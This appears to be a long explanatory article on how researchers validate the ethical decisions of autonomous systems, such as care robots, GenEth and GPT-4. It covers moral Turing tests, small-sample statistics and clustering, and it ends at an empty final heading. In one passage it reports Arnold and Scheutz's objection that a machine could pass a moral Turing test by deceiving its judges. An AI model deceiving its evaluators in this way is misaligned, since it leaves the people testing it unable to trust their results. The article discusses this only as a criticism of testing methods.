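# Validating the ethical decisions of autonomous systems with few test participants and immature methods

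## What does it mean to validate a machine's ethical decisions?

Machine ethics is the design and study of machines whose choices take moral considerations into account, such as care robots, driverless vehicles, software agents and chatbots. Validating their ethical decisions means gathering evidence that they choose acceptably in actual use. In the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues contrast this with judging a thermostat, which works if the heating comes on below a set temperature. There is no equally clear test of whether a machine cares for the elderly in a morally acceptable way. People disagree about the right choice, and researchers testing a machine usually have few people to ask and no agreed way of asking them.

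A home-care robot might remind an elderly woman to take a tablet, and she might refuse. The robot could then remind her again in half an hour or tell a nurse. If the tablet is an antibiotic for a serious infection, waiting may harm her. If it is a mild painkiller, messaging the nurse looks more like informing on her. She may also have a reason for refusing that the robot has no information about, such as having already taken the tablet.

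Versions of this case have been around for about twenty years. The computer scientist Louise Dennis lists patient compliance among the field's example problems in her slides *Evaluating Machine Ethics*. A public survey on the robotics site Robohub was about what a robot should do when "Annie", an elderly woman living at home, refuses her medication.

### Verification, validation and what a score means

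Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation means checking that the system and its specification do what is needed in actual use. Dennis repeats the engineers' phrase that verification is checking whether the developers built the system right, and validation is checking whether they built the right system.

Suppose the care robot's specification has only one rule, which is to tell the nurse within ten minutes if the patient twice refuses a drug on the critical list. Verification would establish that the software obeys this rule in all conditions, including when the battery is low or the patient has left the room. This is worth doing because small faults can have large moral effects. In the review *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), Nallur discusses a robot that ranked outcomes by numerical scores for harm and disobedience, and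 observes that a typing error in those scores could have reversed its priorities.

A robot can pass every such check and still be a bad carer. The critical list may be out of date. The nurse may receive forty messages a shift and stop reading them. The patient may refuse her tablets because they make her sick, and would have said so if anyone had asked. These are failures of validation, and checking the software against the rule will not uncover them because the rule itself is wrong.

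Most tests present the machine with a series of situations, called cases (or items, scenarios or vignettes). Testers score the machine's responses against a reference standard, which consists of answers, ratings or rules. Whether the score is trustworthy depends on two further properties of the test.

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it. It can suffer here because the machine may answer the same case differently on another occasion, which is common with chatbots, and because two judges may give the same answer different marks. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure, and a test can be very reliable without it. Suppose a test has 30 medication cases, and the reference standard favours telling the nurse in 24 of them. A robot that always tells the nurse, whatever the drug and whatever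 the patient's reasons, will score 80 per cent each time it takes the test. The score is consistent, but the test is close to worthless as a measure of whether the robot can weigh a patient's autonomy against her health.

That robot also shows why it helps to distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance is producing morally acceptable outputs, whatever the reasons, while moral competence is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. The robot performs well in 24 cases but has no moral competence. The difference matters when the robot moves to a household where most refusals are harmless, because its one habit will usually give the wrong answer there.

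### Judging, comparing and choosing

A tester also has to specify which ability is being tested. *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, by Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, describes the failure to do this as arguably the biggest problem with existing benchmarks. Three abilities are easily confused. Moral judgement is saying whether an option is right, such as whether it is acceptable to tell the nurse without the patient's consent. Option assessment is comparing options, such as whether telling the nurse is better or worse than a second reminder. Moral choice is selecting an option to act on, which for the care robot means sending the message or holding it back.

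A machine can make moral judgements without being able to make moral decisions. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose user asks it to make pornographic material from a photo of an ex-partner. If the chatbot retrieves the information that revenge pornography is wrong, it has made a moral judgement. It has made a moral decision only if it then refuses, although it could have produced the material. They add that benchmarks for language models have mostly tested judgements. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would do in charge of a medicine cabinet.

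Before it can use any of the three abilities, a robot must recognize that there is a moral problem and work out its options. Written tests usually skip this step. In a question such as "remind again or tell the nurse?", the problem has already been identified and the options narrowed to two. In the patient's bedroom, the robot must do this itself, using microphones, cameras and a medication schedule. It might also do better to ask her why she is refusing, an option missing from the test.

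Whether the machine acts or advises also matters. In 2006 Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and a colleague built a program that advised nurses about patients who refuse treatment. In an example Nallur describes, a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save their life. Because the patient may not foresee the consequences, the program treats the refusal as less than fully autonomous and recommends that the nurse try again to change the patient's mind. The nurse can ignore the recommendation. According to Nallur, the program was a proof of concept, and its developers never tested it on site with human users.

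Validating a program that advises nurses means testing both its advice and what nurses do with it, particularly whether they notice when it is bad. A robot that acts on its own has no nurse in between, so its errors reach the patient directly. Testers also cannot assume that the right answers for one kind of system are right for the other. As Dennis and colleagues point out, the right thing for a person to do may not be right for a machine in the same circumstances. For example, a nurse who asks a patient a third time may be showing concern, while a robot that does the same may just be wearing the patient down.

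### How the machines reach their decisions

The way a machine is built affects what a tester can inspect. In a rule-based system, people write the moral rules or the values of outcomes in advance, and the program applies them. Testers can read these rules, but the designers had to foresee the situations they would apply to. A learning system acquires its behaviour from examples or feedback, so there may be no rules to read, and testers have to infer how it makes decisions from what it does. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and gradually settles on the actions that earn the most. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found that most researchers who try to make such programs ethical change the rewards or the resulting policy for choosing actions. Language models are learning systems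 trained on very large amounts of text. They are easy to question because they answer in words, but a fluent answer doesn't establish how the model would act, and the same question can draw a different answer next time. Many systems combine written rules with learning.

The hybrid method in *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) shows how much human judgement a formal method can involve. Its program learns a principle from cases that ethicists have already decided. The program represents each possible action as a row of whole numbers, one for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. It then subtracts the numbers of the worse action from those of the better one.

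Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the care robot's antibiotic case, telling the nurse scores 2 on preventing harm and −1 on respecting autonomy, or (2, −1), and reminding again scores (−2, 1). The ethicists prefer telling the nurse, so subtracting the rejected action's scores from the preferred action's gives (4, −2). For the mild painkiller, telling the nurse scores (0, −1) and reminding again scores (0, 1). The ethicists prefer the reminder, so the difference is (0, 2). The program searches for minimum differences that accept every preferred choice and exclude every rejected one. One clause of its principle could be to prefer an action that scores at least 1 higher on preventing harm. A second clause would have to cover the painkiller.

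A computer can verify that the finished principle fits all the training cases. Validation has to address whether −2 was a fair description of what a missed antibiotic does to this particular patient, and whether the ethicists were right. Anderson and Anderson respond to the worry about disagreement by saying that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. That is a sensible limit on what to build, but it assumes that somebody has asked enough ethicists to know where they disagree.

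### Three jobs for people

People have three roles in these studies. Some supply the reference answers, some score what the machine does, and others use the machine as patients, nurses or passengers. "Few participants" means something different for each role.

Reference answers can come from ordinary people, experts or the law, and Tolmeijer and colleagues criticize all three sources. Popular opinion varies between cultures and has at times approved of slavery. Experts in ethics are sometimes deeply divided. The law doesn't cover most of everyday morality: lying is usually legal, yet people would be outraged by a care robot that lied to them all day. The survey on Robohub argued for asking potential users because their acceptance will decide whether care robots succeed. Their acceptance is useful to know, but it doesn't show that a robot's decisions are right.

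A reference standard based on only a few people's answers is doubtful. Suppose nurses are evenly split on whether to report that a patient refused a painkiller. Three nurses picked at random will still all agree a quarter of the time (a one in eight chance that all say yes, and the same that all say no). The researcher would then record a consensus that does not exist among nurses as a whole. Testing the robot on more cases does not fix this, because the researcher is still comparing its decisions with the same three nurses' answers.

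Validation also requires enough scorers to judge, for example, whether the robot's message to the nurse was tactful enough or its explanation to the patient was honest. With one scorer, a low mark may reflect a poor robot or a severe scorer, and there is no way to tell which from the data. At least two scorers are needed to calculate inter-rater reliability, the degree to which independent judges give the same case the same score beyond chance. If the ethicist who wrote the reference answers also does the scoring, the result partly measures that ethicist's consistency.

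Users are the hardest to replace, because validation concerns actual use. If one patient in twenty would start hiding her tablets to stop the robot from reporting her, a trial with ten patients has about a 60 per cent chance of including no such patient (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599). In that case, the researchers would see ten satisfactory households and miss a serious problem. A thousand replies to an online survey would not help much, because the respondents would be giving opinions about a robot they had only imagined living with.

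Studies with users have been uncommon. Nallur compares ten implementations and notes whether the developers evaluated each one with a user study or in simulation. Three had a user study and five had a simulation. Four had neither, although the developers checked the choices of one of these, a planner for unmanned aircraft, mathematically.

### What researchers had checked by 2020, and since

The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues gives the fullest count of how researchers evaluated their machines. They searched eight publication databases, followed up related work by hand, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines. Most of the papers dealt with machines that select or carry out actions, and about 15 per cent with machines that judge actions but leave a person to act.

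The survey sorted evaluations into four groups. A test compares the machine's output with answers from non-experts, experts or laws. A proof shows by logic or exhaustive computer search that the machine meets its specification, but it assumes that the specification is correct and that people accept it. An informal evaluation walks through a few example scenarios or reports that the results look reasonable. The fourth group covers work for which the survey found no evaluation. For the care robot, an informal evaluation might be one scripted scene in which the patient refuses an antibiotic and the robot calls the nurse, which shows little more than that the program runs.

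Over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, and the rest used tests or proofs in about equal numbers. So only about a quarter had compared a machine's decisions with any outside standard of right and wrong. Classifying the papers took some judgement. When Tolmeijer and colleagues sent their classifications to the original researchers, 18 of 45 replied and 12 of those proposed changes, mostly minor, which led to corrections for four papers. Errors on that scale would not change the overall proportions much.

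Tolmeijer and colleagues allow that an informal evaluation may be enough for a paper that aims to build theory. They also think people exaggerate the practical difficulty of evaluation, since experts and the public largely agree on what decent behaviour is in many ordinary settings. This seems right about much of what a care robot does, and it suggests starting with those settings. Nallur found that the most popular method was instead to simulate a dilemma, such as the trolley problem (a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone steers it towards one), and to count the machine a success if it resolved the dilemma in a particular way. He defends this practice as the best available, because engineers need some objective check and nobody had proposed another. But a machine's choice in the trolley problem is poor evidence of how it will respond when a patient refuses tablets, so passing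 such a check does not bring a care robot any closer to being safe to leave with a patient.

The survey is now old and covered almost nothing that resembles a modern language model. Later reviews use different samples, so they cannot establish a clear trend, but they do not report that the problem has gone away. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) found no standard metric or generally accepted evaluation method. Nearly half of the papers they examined on systems with rules or values fixed in advance had no evaluation, while most papers on systems that learn from data had one, usually a comparison with human opinions. Vishwanath and colleagues found that very few reinforcement learning teams shared a test setting, and that teams generally compared their programs with versions that had no ethics in them. Outperforming a care robot that ignores refusals altogether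 is a weak test, and it does not help a hospital choose between two ethical robots.

In 2026, Dennis and colleagues still describe a field of small prototypes and toy examples. They attribute this to researchers' aims, which have mainly been to work out designs and to show that a program can implement a particular moral theory. Checking the program against the theory is natural for that purpose. People considering putting a machine in someone's home want to know more ordinary things, such as whether a healthcare system will put a patient's welfare above its designers' sponsorship deals with drug companies, or whether a household robot will leave its task to stop a child from falling down the stairs.

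## What have tests with human judges found?

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a computer should count as intelligent if the people questioning it cannot tell its answers from a person's. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the idea to ethics in 2000. In their moral Turing test, judges compare a person's and a machine's answers to moral questions, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which.

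*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) recounts the objection that a machine could fail this version of the test by giving better answers than people do. For example, judges might identify a care robot as a machine because it discusses a patient's refusal more patiently than nurses have time to. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative version, in which judges say whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

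Neither version needs an answer key, which is attractive where people disagree about the right answers. But the judges' opinions become the standard, so a pass can be no more informative than those opinions.

### Five ethicists and a program that learns from cases

Anderson and Anderson's Ethical Turing Test was inspired by the moral Turing test but differs greatly from it. Ethicists answer the same multiple-choice questions as the program, and the testers count the matching answers. Nobody tries to identify the machine or judges whose answer is better. The program passes if a "significant number" of answers match, but Anderson and Anderson don't specify a figure.

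The program they tested, GenEth, learned from cases including one in which a car must decide whether to take control from a driver who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. The program scores each option on five duties, in this order: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. Taking control scores (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver in charge scores (0, 0, 1, −1, 1). The right answer is to leave the driver in charge, so the program subtracts the scores for taking control from the scores for leaving the driver in charge, which gives (0, 0, 2, −2, 2).

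GenEth starts from a rule so loose that it accepts any choice, then raises the minimum differences until the rule excludes the wrong choice in every training case. If that also excludes a right choice, the program adds another clause that accepts it. In a second driving case, someone is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason, and the car should take control. A clause that made the car take over whenever this reduced speeding would cover that case, but it would also stop the driver on the way to hospital. The finished clause therefore applies only if taking over improves the speed-limit score by at least 1 and does not lower the harm-prevention score by more than 1. Taking over from the hospital driver lowers it by 2, so the clause does not apply.

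GenEth needed five clauses to fit its six driving cases, nearly one per case, which is a good reason to test it on new cases.

The test had 28 questions in four domains: reminding patients about medication, deciding whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists each answered all of them. They agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every question. The paper's text mistakenly calls two different people "Ethicist 3" and gives 28 as the number of questions in each domain rather than in all. The totals are sound, though, since the five ethicists disagreed with the program 0, 3, 3, 4 and 7 times, which accounts for the other 17 answers.

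The project's own ethicist was the only one who never disagreed with the program. Leaving out those 28 answers gives 95 matches out of 112, or 85 per cent, which is not much lower, but it weakens the claim about majorities more. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with no more than two dissenters on any question, so six questions had two dissenters and five had one. On those six questions, the four outside ethicists split evenly, and the project's ethicist supplied the majority. Among the outsiders alone, a majority agreed with the program on 22 of the 28 questions.

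GenEth's perfect agreement with the project's ethicist suggests that it had captured one person's judgement. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* makes this criticism of MedEthEx, the Andersons' 2006 system for advising on patients who refuse treatment. MedEthEx needs a single definitive answer to each training case and cannot learn from two trainers who disagree, so at best it approximates the ethicist who trained it. GenEth is supposed to learn from a consensus, and the four outsiders were the test's only independent check on whether one existed.

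The choice of questions also helped the program. Of the 28 questions, 17 were training cases, which GenEth's rule has to fit, so on those the outsiders were checking the answers that people had given the program. Only the other 11 could test whether the rule extends to new cases. A chart in the paper distinguishes the two kinds of question, but the 88 per cent combines them. If all 17 disagreements had been on the new questions, the outsiders would have agreed with the program on only 27 of 44 answers there, or 61 per cent, and the overall score would still have been 88 per cent.

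Even the new questions were not very different from those in the training set. In one of the two new driving questions, there is a bale of hay in the road and the driver starts to brake. The training set already had a case with a bale of hay and a braking driver, with another vehicle close behind.

The 88 per cent also needs a baseline. GenEth compares two actions at a time, so a coin toss would match an ethicist about half the time. A car that always took control would be right in four of the six driving cases used for training.

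Anderson and Anderson think they could raise the score by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. This is reasonable if an ethicist misread a question, but it would raise the score without improving the program. It would also make the relevant features easier to identify, which is the wrong part of the test to make easier. People already identify these features for GenEth, and a robot in a patient's bedroom would not have that help.

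The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are unlikely to hand such a sensitive decision to a machine. That may be right, but the care robot faces a similar decision when a patient refuses an antibiotic. All five ethicists agreed with the program, and so with one another, on 17 of the 28 questions. Some everyday cases do seem to have answers that ethicists share, but five people are too few to show how widely those answers are shared.

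### A few hundred members of the public

Aharoni and colleagues had far more judges. Their ten short scenarios described five moral wrongs, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each act was or was not wrong, and picked the best explanation for each act. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, the same questions and kept its first answer to each. US adults then compared the two explanations for each act side by side, without knowing that a machine had written any of them.

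The analysis covered 286 people, since 363 agreed to take part and the exclusions listed in the paper remove 77. The abstract, however, gives the number as 299.

For each of ten qualities, participants picked the better explanation in each pair or said they had no preference. Aharoni and colleagues report that GPT-4 led on intelligence by an average of about three pairs in ten. It led by about two pairs on which explanation people agreed with, and by about one each on virtue and fairness. There was no difference on compassion. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, but by a smaller margin than the phrase "rated as superior" might suggest.

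The researchers next revealed that a chatbot had written one explanation in each pair and asked participants to find it. They had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but about 71 per cent of the guesses were correct. Dolan (2024) reports in the news story *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* that participants were right in about 80 per cent of cases, but 80 per cent is the share of participants who were right more than half the time. Before the reveal, only seven people had suspected a non-human author. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative moral Turing test but failed the original one, perhaps because its answers were too polished, as Allen, Varner and Zinser had worried could happen.

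These results don't show whether GPT-4's answers were right. Using 286 judges instead of five gives a much more precise estimate of what US adults prefer, but even 28,600 judges would show only what they prefer. In the robbery example, both explanations conclude that the act is wrong. The student's refers to the robber's bad intentions and the harm to an innocent man, while GPT-4's refers to the victim's right to safety and autonomy. Someone who prefers GPT-4's explanation therefore prefers its argument for a verdict that nobody disputes. The same person might like a care robot's eloquent explanation of why it told the nurse, even if the robot should have kept quiet.

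*Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks mainly assess whether a model reproduces the spread of human values. Such assessments belong to descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe, and don't address the normative question of what is right.

The study also covered few cases, despite its many judges. Participants saw ten answers from GPT-4, one for each scenario. A language model can answer the same scenario differently the next time, and adding judges does not make up for having only one answer to each.

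Aharoni and colleagues do not claim to have shown that GPT-4 is a good moral adviser. They point out that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and they worry that people will act on bad advice because it sounds good. On that reading, GPT-4's high ratings are partly a warning, because wrong answers are more dangerous when they are persuasive.

### What later studies add

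Aharoni told Dolan that the study should be replicated and extended, ideally with philosophy professors for comparison. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) partly did this in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. Their model compared well with an expert, so GPT-4's earlier success probably wasn't just a result of being compared with first-year students. However, this finding is also about how the advice struck its readers.

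Readers may have been responding to the writing rather than the moral content. GPT-4's explanations averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. When participants said how the two differed, 70 per cent mentioned length and 70 per cent mentioned word choice. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the ratings to style.

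*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) provides some evidence on this, although it reports a related experiment, not a direct replication. The researchers collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two GPT-3.5-family models, which are now very old. Some scenarios had no moral content. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway trolley, or personal ones, such as pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. Then 230 new participants guessed who had written each answer and said whether they agreed with it.

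The judges identified the author correctly 64 per cent of the time with the older model and 71 per cent with the newer one. They agreed more with people on non-moral questions and more with the machines on personal dilemmas, although the preference for the machines was statistically clear only for the newer model. The researchers also had a language model shorten the older model's answers and add typos. With these rewritten answers, the judges' accuracy on the personal dilemmas fell below 60 per cent, and they agreed about equally with the human and machine answers.

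The evidence for the style explanation is mixed. Length and typos predicted whether participants thought a person had written an answer, but not whether they agreed with it. Style may affect agreement indirectly, by changing who readers think wrote the answer.

Participants also agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, regardless of who wrote them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. The effect could partly run the other way, with people attributing answers to a machine because they disliked them. Either explanation is a problem for testers, because judges can still guess who wrote an unlabelled answer. This was less of a problem for Aharoni and colleagues, whose participants rarely used chatbots and hardly suspected that one was involved. Testers today should probably ask judges who they thought wrote each answer and check whether the scores depend on it.

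A more serious problem is that a scenario can pick out the morally relevant facts for the machine. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes two experiments comparing six leading language models with non-experts and professional philosophers. On standard vignettes, the models generally did better than the non-experts. The second experiment used new scenarios that mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant detail, and several models were significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, accordingly describe the models' good results as coming "under favourable conditions". The scenarios in Aharoni's study were favourable in the same way, since each was about a sentence long and contained no irrelevant detail. Newer models may well be better at picking out the relevant facts, but a test that leaves out irrelevant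 detail cannot show whether they are.

### Twenty people and a negative result

Small studies can be useful when they report failure. Seakgwa's (2024) master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, started from a design called Genet (unrelated to GenEth), which lets users choose the moral theory their machine will follow. Most people cannot say whether they are utilitarians, so the design needs a way to identify each user's moral theory.

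Seakgwa built three prototypes that assign an ethical theory to a person. One used questionnaires from cognitive science, such as a scale that measures how utilitarian someone is. Another presented scenarios about values, as researchers in human-computer interaction do, and the third used thought experiments, as in knowledge engineering. He tested them online with 20 people, checking how easy the prototypes were to use and whether the theory each one assigned to a person fitted that person's responses to separate moral statements and scenarios.

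All three had acceptable usability scores and were about equally inaccurate. Even the questionnaires that psychologists had already validated did not predict people's moral judgements.

With 20 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.44 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. It also can't show that the three prototypes are equally good or bad, and Seakgwa says the results have limited generalizability. But a tool for setting a care robot's moral theory should strongly predict the owner's judgements, and a strong link would probably have shown up even with 20 people. The finding is therefore some evidence against building robots around a single theory per user.

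It also helps that he measured accuracy separately, because if he had asked only whether people found the prototypes easy to use, he would have reported three successes.

### Resemblance or accountable reasoning

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object to moral Turing tests altogether. They argue that such a test rewards a machine for resembling a moral person, so the machine could pass by deceiving the judges or by reaching acceptable answers through bad reasoning. The test might also hold the machine to a human standard when the machine could meet a higher one. They prefer verification, by which they mean designing the system to represent its norms explicitly and base its decisions on them, so that an inspector can follow its reasoning and predict its behaviour. A care robot built this way could produce a record showing that it messaged the nurse because the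 patient had twice refused a drug on the critical list.

Using a moral Turing test does not require defining morality as imitation. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) argues that passing is enough to show that a machine acts morally, but failing does not show that it doesn't. A machine that acts morally but fails because it is recognizably unlike a person, or better than one, is therefore not a counterexample. People also judge each other mostly by behaviour. A hospital cannot inspect a nurse's reasoning, so it relies on references and on how she treats patients. Even a robot whose reasoning is transparent will make mistakes if its critical list is out of date.

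This reply works in principle, but it does little to support the tests that researchers have run. For a pass to be sufficient, it has to be very hard to pass without acting morally. Nobody would hire a nurse based on ten written paragraphs about robbery and funeral dress, and language models have been trained on many such paragraphs. A proper behavioural test would need to be long and varied, and to include some choices with consequences.

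This argument is a stronger objection to GenEth's test than to GenEth itself. When GenEth selects an action, a user can see which clause was responsible and trace that clause to the training cases behind it. In the case of the speeding driver, an inspector can find the harm-prevention clause and the hospital case, and dispute either. This traceability is much of what Arnold and Scheutz want, but the Ethical Turing Test did not measure it. A table listing the same 28 answers, with no principle behind them, would also have scored 123 out of 140.

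GPT-4 has no such clause. It will explain any answer on request, but the explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe how it reached the answer. Aharoni and colleagues asked judges to rate these explanations, but such ratings cannot establish how the model reached its answers.

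## How much can a handful of participants show?

GenEth's 88 per cent agreement came from five ethicists answering 28 questions each. Five other ethicists, or 28 other questions, would probably have produced a different figure. A confidence interval indicates how much the figure might vary. If researchers calculate 95 per cent confidence intervals in many studies, and the method's assumptions hold, about 95 per cent of those intervals will contain the true value. Anderson and Anderson reported no interval, but their counts are enough to calculate one. Its width depends on whether each answer or each ethicist is treated as one piece of evidence.

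### Counting answers or counting ethicists

The simplest method treats the 140 answers as independent, like 140 tosses of a biased coin. The standard error, which is the typical gap between an observed percentage and the true one, is then √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed proportion and n is the number of answers. Here it is √(0.879 × 0.121/140), or 2.8 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed percentage gives an interval from 82 to 93 per cent. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1, runs from 81 to 92 per cent.

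But each ethicist gave 28 of the answers. An ethicist who thinks machines should almost never override people may disagree with the program repeatedly for that one reason. Without the project's own ethicist, the other four disagreed with the program 3, 3, 4 and 7 times, which is 85 per cent agreement over 112 answers. A more cautious calculation treats each of these four ethicists as a single observation:

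1. The mean number of disagreements is (3 + 3 + 4 + 7)/4 = 4.25 out of 28.
2. The four counts differ from this mean by −1.25, −1.25, −0.25 and 2.75. The squares of these differences add up to 10.75. Dividing by 3 (one less than the number of ethicists) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.89.
3. Dividing the standard deviation by √4 gives a standard error of 0.95 questions, or 3.4 percentage points.
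4. Multiplying by 3.18 gives a margin of 3.01 questions, or 10.8 points. The interval runs from 74 to 96 per cent.

The 3.18 comes from the t distribution. It replaces 1.96 because a standard deviation based on four people is itself very uncertain.

This multiplier accounts for nearly all the extra width, because the standard error would also be 3.4 points if the 112 answers were independent. The four ethicists therefore differed from one another about as much as chance would produce, with no sign that some were generally less inclined to agree with the program. But four people are too few to show that ethicists in general are this similar, and the wider interval allows for the possibility that they are not.

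The t-interval assumes that the four are a random sample of ethicists, but Anderson and Anderson don't explain how they recruited them. It also assumes that ethicists' scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and four scores are too few to confirm that. Finally, it applies only to the 28 questions used, most of which the program had trained on, so it can't correct for a test that was too easy.

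### The cost of clustering

Several answers from one person or about one case form a cluster. The effect of clustering on the precision of the average depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between clusters. When ρ is 0, two answers from the same cluster are no more alike than any other two, and when ρ is 1, they are identical. With m answers in each cluster, the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would provide the same information.

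The GenEth questions are an example, with each question as a cluster of four answers. Seventeen questions had no dissenters among the four outside ethicists, five had one and six had two. The variance of these 28 counts is 0.69. If dissent were scattered at random, it would be 4 × 0.152 × 0.848, or about 0.52. The ratio of the two variances, before rounding, is 1.34. Setting 1 + (4 − 1)ρ equal to 1.34 gives a ρ of about 0.11, and the 112 answers are worth about 112/1.34, or 84, independent ones.

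That is a mild penalty, but it grows with the number of ethicists. If 100 ethicists had answered the same 28 questions, the design effect would be 1 + 99 × 0.11, or 11.9, and their 2,800 answers would be equivalent to about 235 independent ones. Adding more ethicists could never raise that equivalent number above 28/0.11, or about 255.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the formula against real tests of language models. In one set of mathematics problems, many questions are variants of the same template, with different names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 questions from 100 templates, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. When Qiu instead drew ten variants of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The 95 per cent confidence intervals that ignored this clustering contained the true score only about half the time.

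In a separate set of pilot questions, ρ was 0.74. With ten variants per template, the design effect is therefore 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, so scores should vary √7.7, or 2.8, times as much. They varied 3.5 times as much. The textbook formula applies to an unlimited supply of templates, and Qiu had few. Once Qiu allowed for this, the prediction was almost exact.

A tester could easily make the same mistake with a care robot by taking ten stories about a patient refusing tablets and changing the drug and the patient's name ten times in each. If the variants were as alike as Qiu's, the 100 cases would give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Moral variants may be less alike, since changing the drug from a painkiller to an antibiotic can alter the right answer, but the tester should measure ρ before assuming this. Qiu recommends estimating ρ from earlier results, because a test built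 from only two or three sources gives almost no information about how much sources differ.

The same problem arises when a few people rate many answers. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. They simulated a comparison between two models, one slightly worse than the other, and calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 if the analysis ignored that the same people had rated many conversations. If the analysis took this into account, the p-value was 0.045, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

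### Why cases are a sample too

Testing a care robot on 28 situations is useful only if the results indicate how it will handle others, so the situations are a sample, just as the judges are. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, points out that most researchers would doubt a study comparing five highly variable people with five others, yet many accept studies that use equally few pictures or words.

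Suppose two robots are equally good overall, but the ten cases in a test happen to suit one of them. A test with three judges might not detect a difference, but one with three thousand almost certainly will, and an analysis that treats the cases as fixed will report it as a real difference between the robots. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that the false positive rate can rise towards 100 per cent as researchers add participants.

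If every judge scores every case, the variance of the average score has three parts:

variance = V(judges)/J + V(cases)/C + V(rest)/(J × C)

Here J is the number of judges and C is the number of cases. V(judges) measures how much judges differ in general severity, V(cases) measures how much cases differ in difficulty, and V(rest) covers all other variation. Adding judges shrinks the V(judges) and V(rest) terms but does not change the V(cases) term. The table gives standard errors for an agreement rate of 85 per cent, using invented figures of 5 per cent for the share of variation due to judges and 20 per cent for the share due to cases.

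| Judges | 28 cases | 280 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 40 | 3.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 400 | 3.1 points | 1.0 points |

With 28 cases, going from 40 judges to 400 reduces the standard error by only 0.3 points. Adding cases would help far more. With only four judges, however, even 280 cases leave a large error, because the judges may be unusual.

In language experiments, having too few test items or too few participants can make an effect hard to detect. In simulations based on a study of how people produce words, *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language production* (2024) found that 20 items gave less than a 60 per cent chance of detecting an effect, even with 96 participants. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found that the chance also dropped sharply when only a few people judged 100 documents between them. For reaction-time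 experiments, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 items. The advice to have plenty of both people and items also applies to studies of moral judgement, but the figure of 1,600 doesn't carry over directly because moral judgements may be more or less noisy than reaction times.

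A tester who can collect only 1,000 ratings must choose between many cases with few ratings each and fewer cases with many ratings each. The evidence on which is better is mixed. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating on each document than with two ratings on each of half as many. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that up to 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible.

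The disagreement probably reflects different goals. In simulations by Pandita and colleagues, one rating per item was sometimes enough for measures based on the most popular answer, but measures of how well a model matched the full spread of opinions tended to need many. If nurses largely agree about a set of cases, a tester should write more cases. If the question is how divided nurses are about reporting a refused painkiller, many nurses should judge each case.

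### What a clean record rules out

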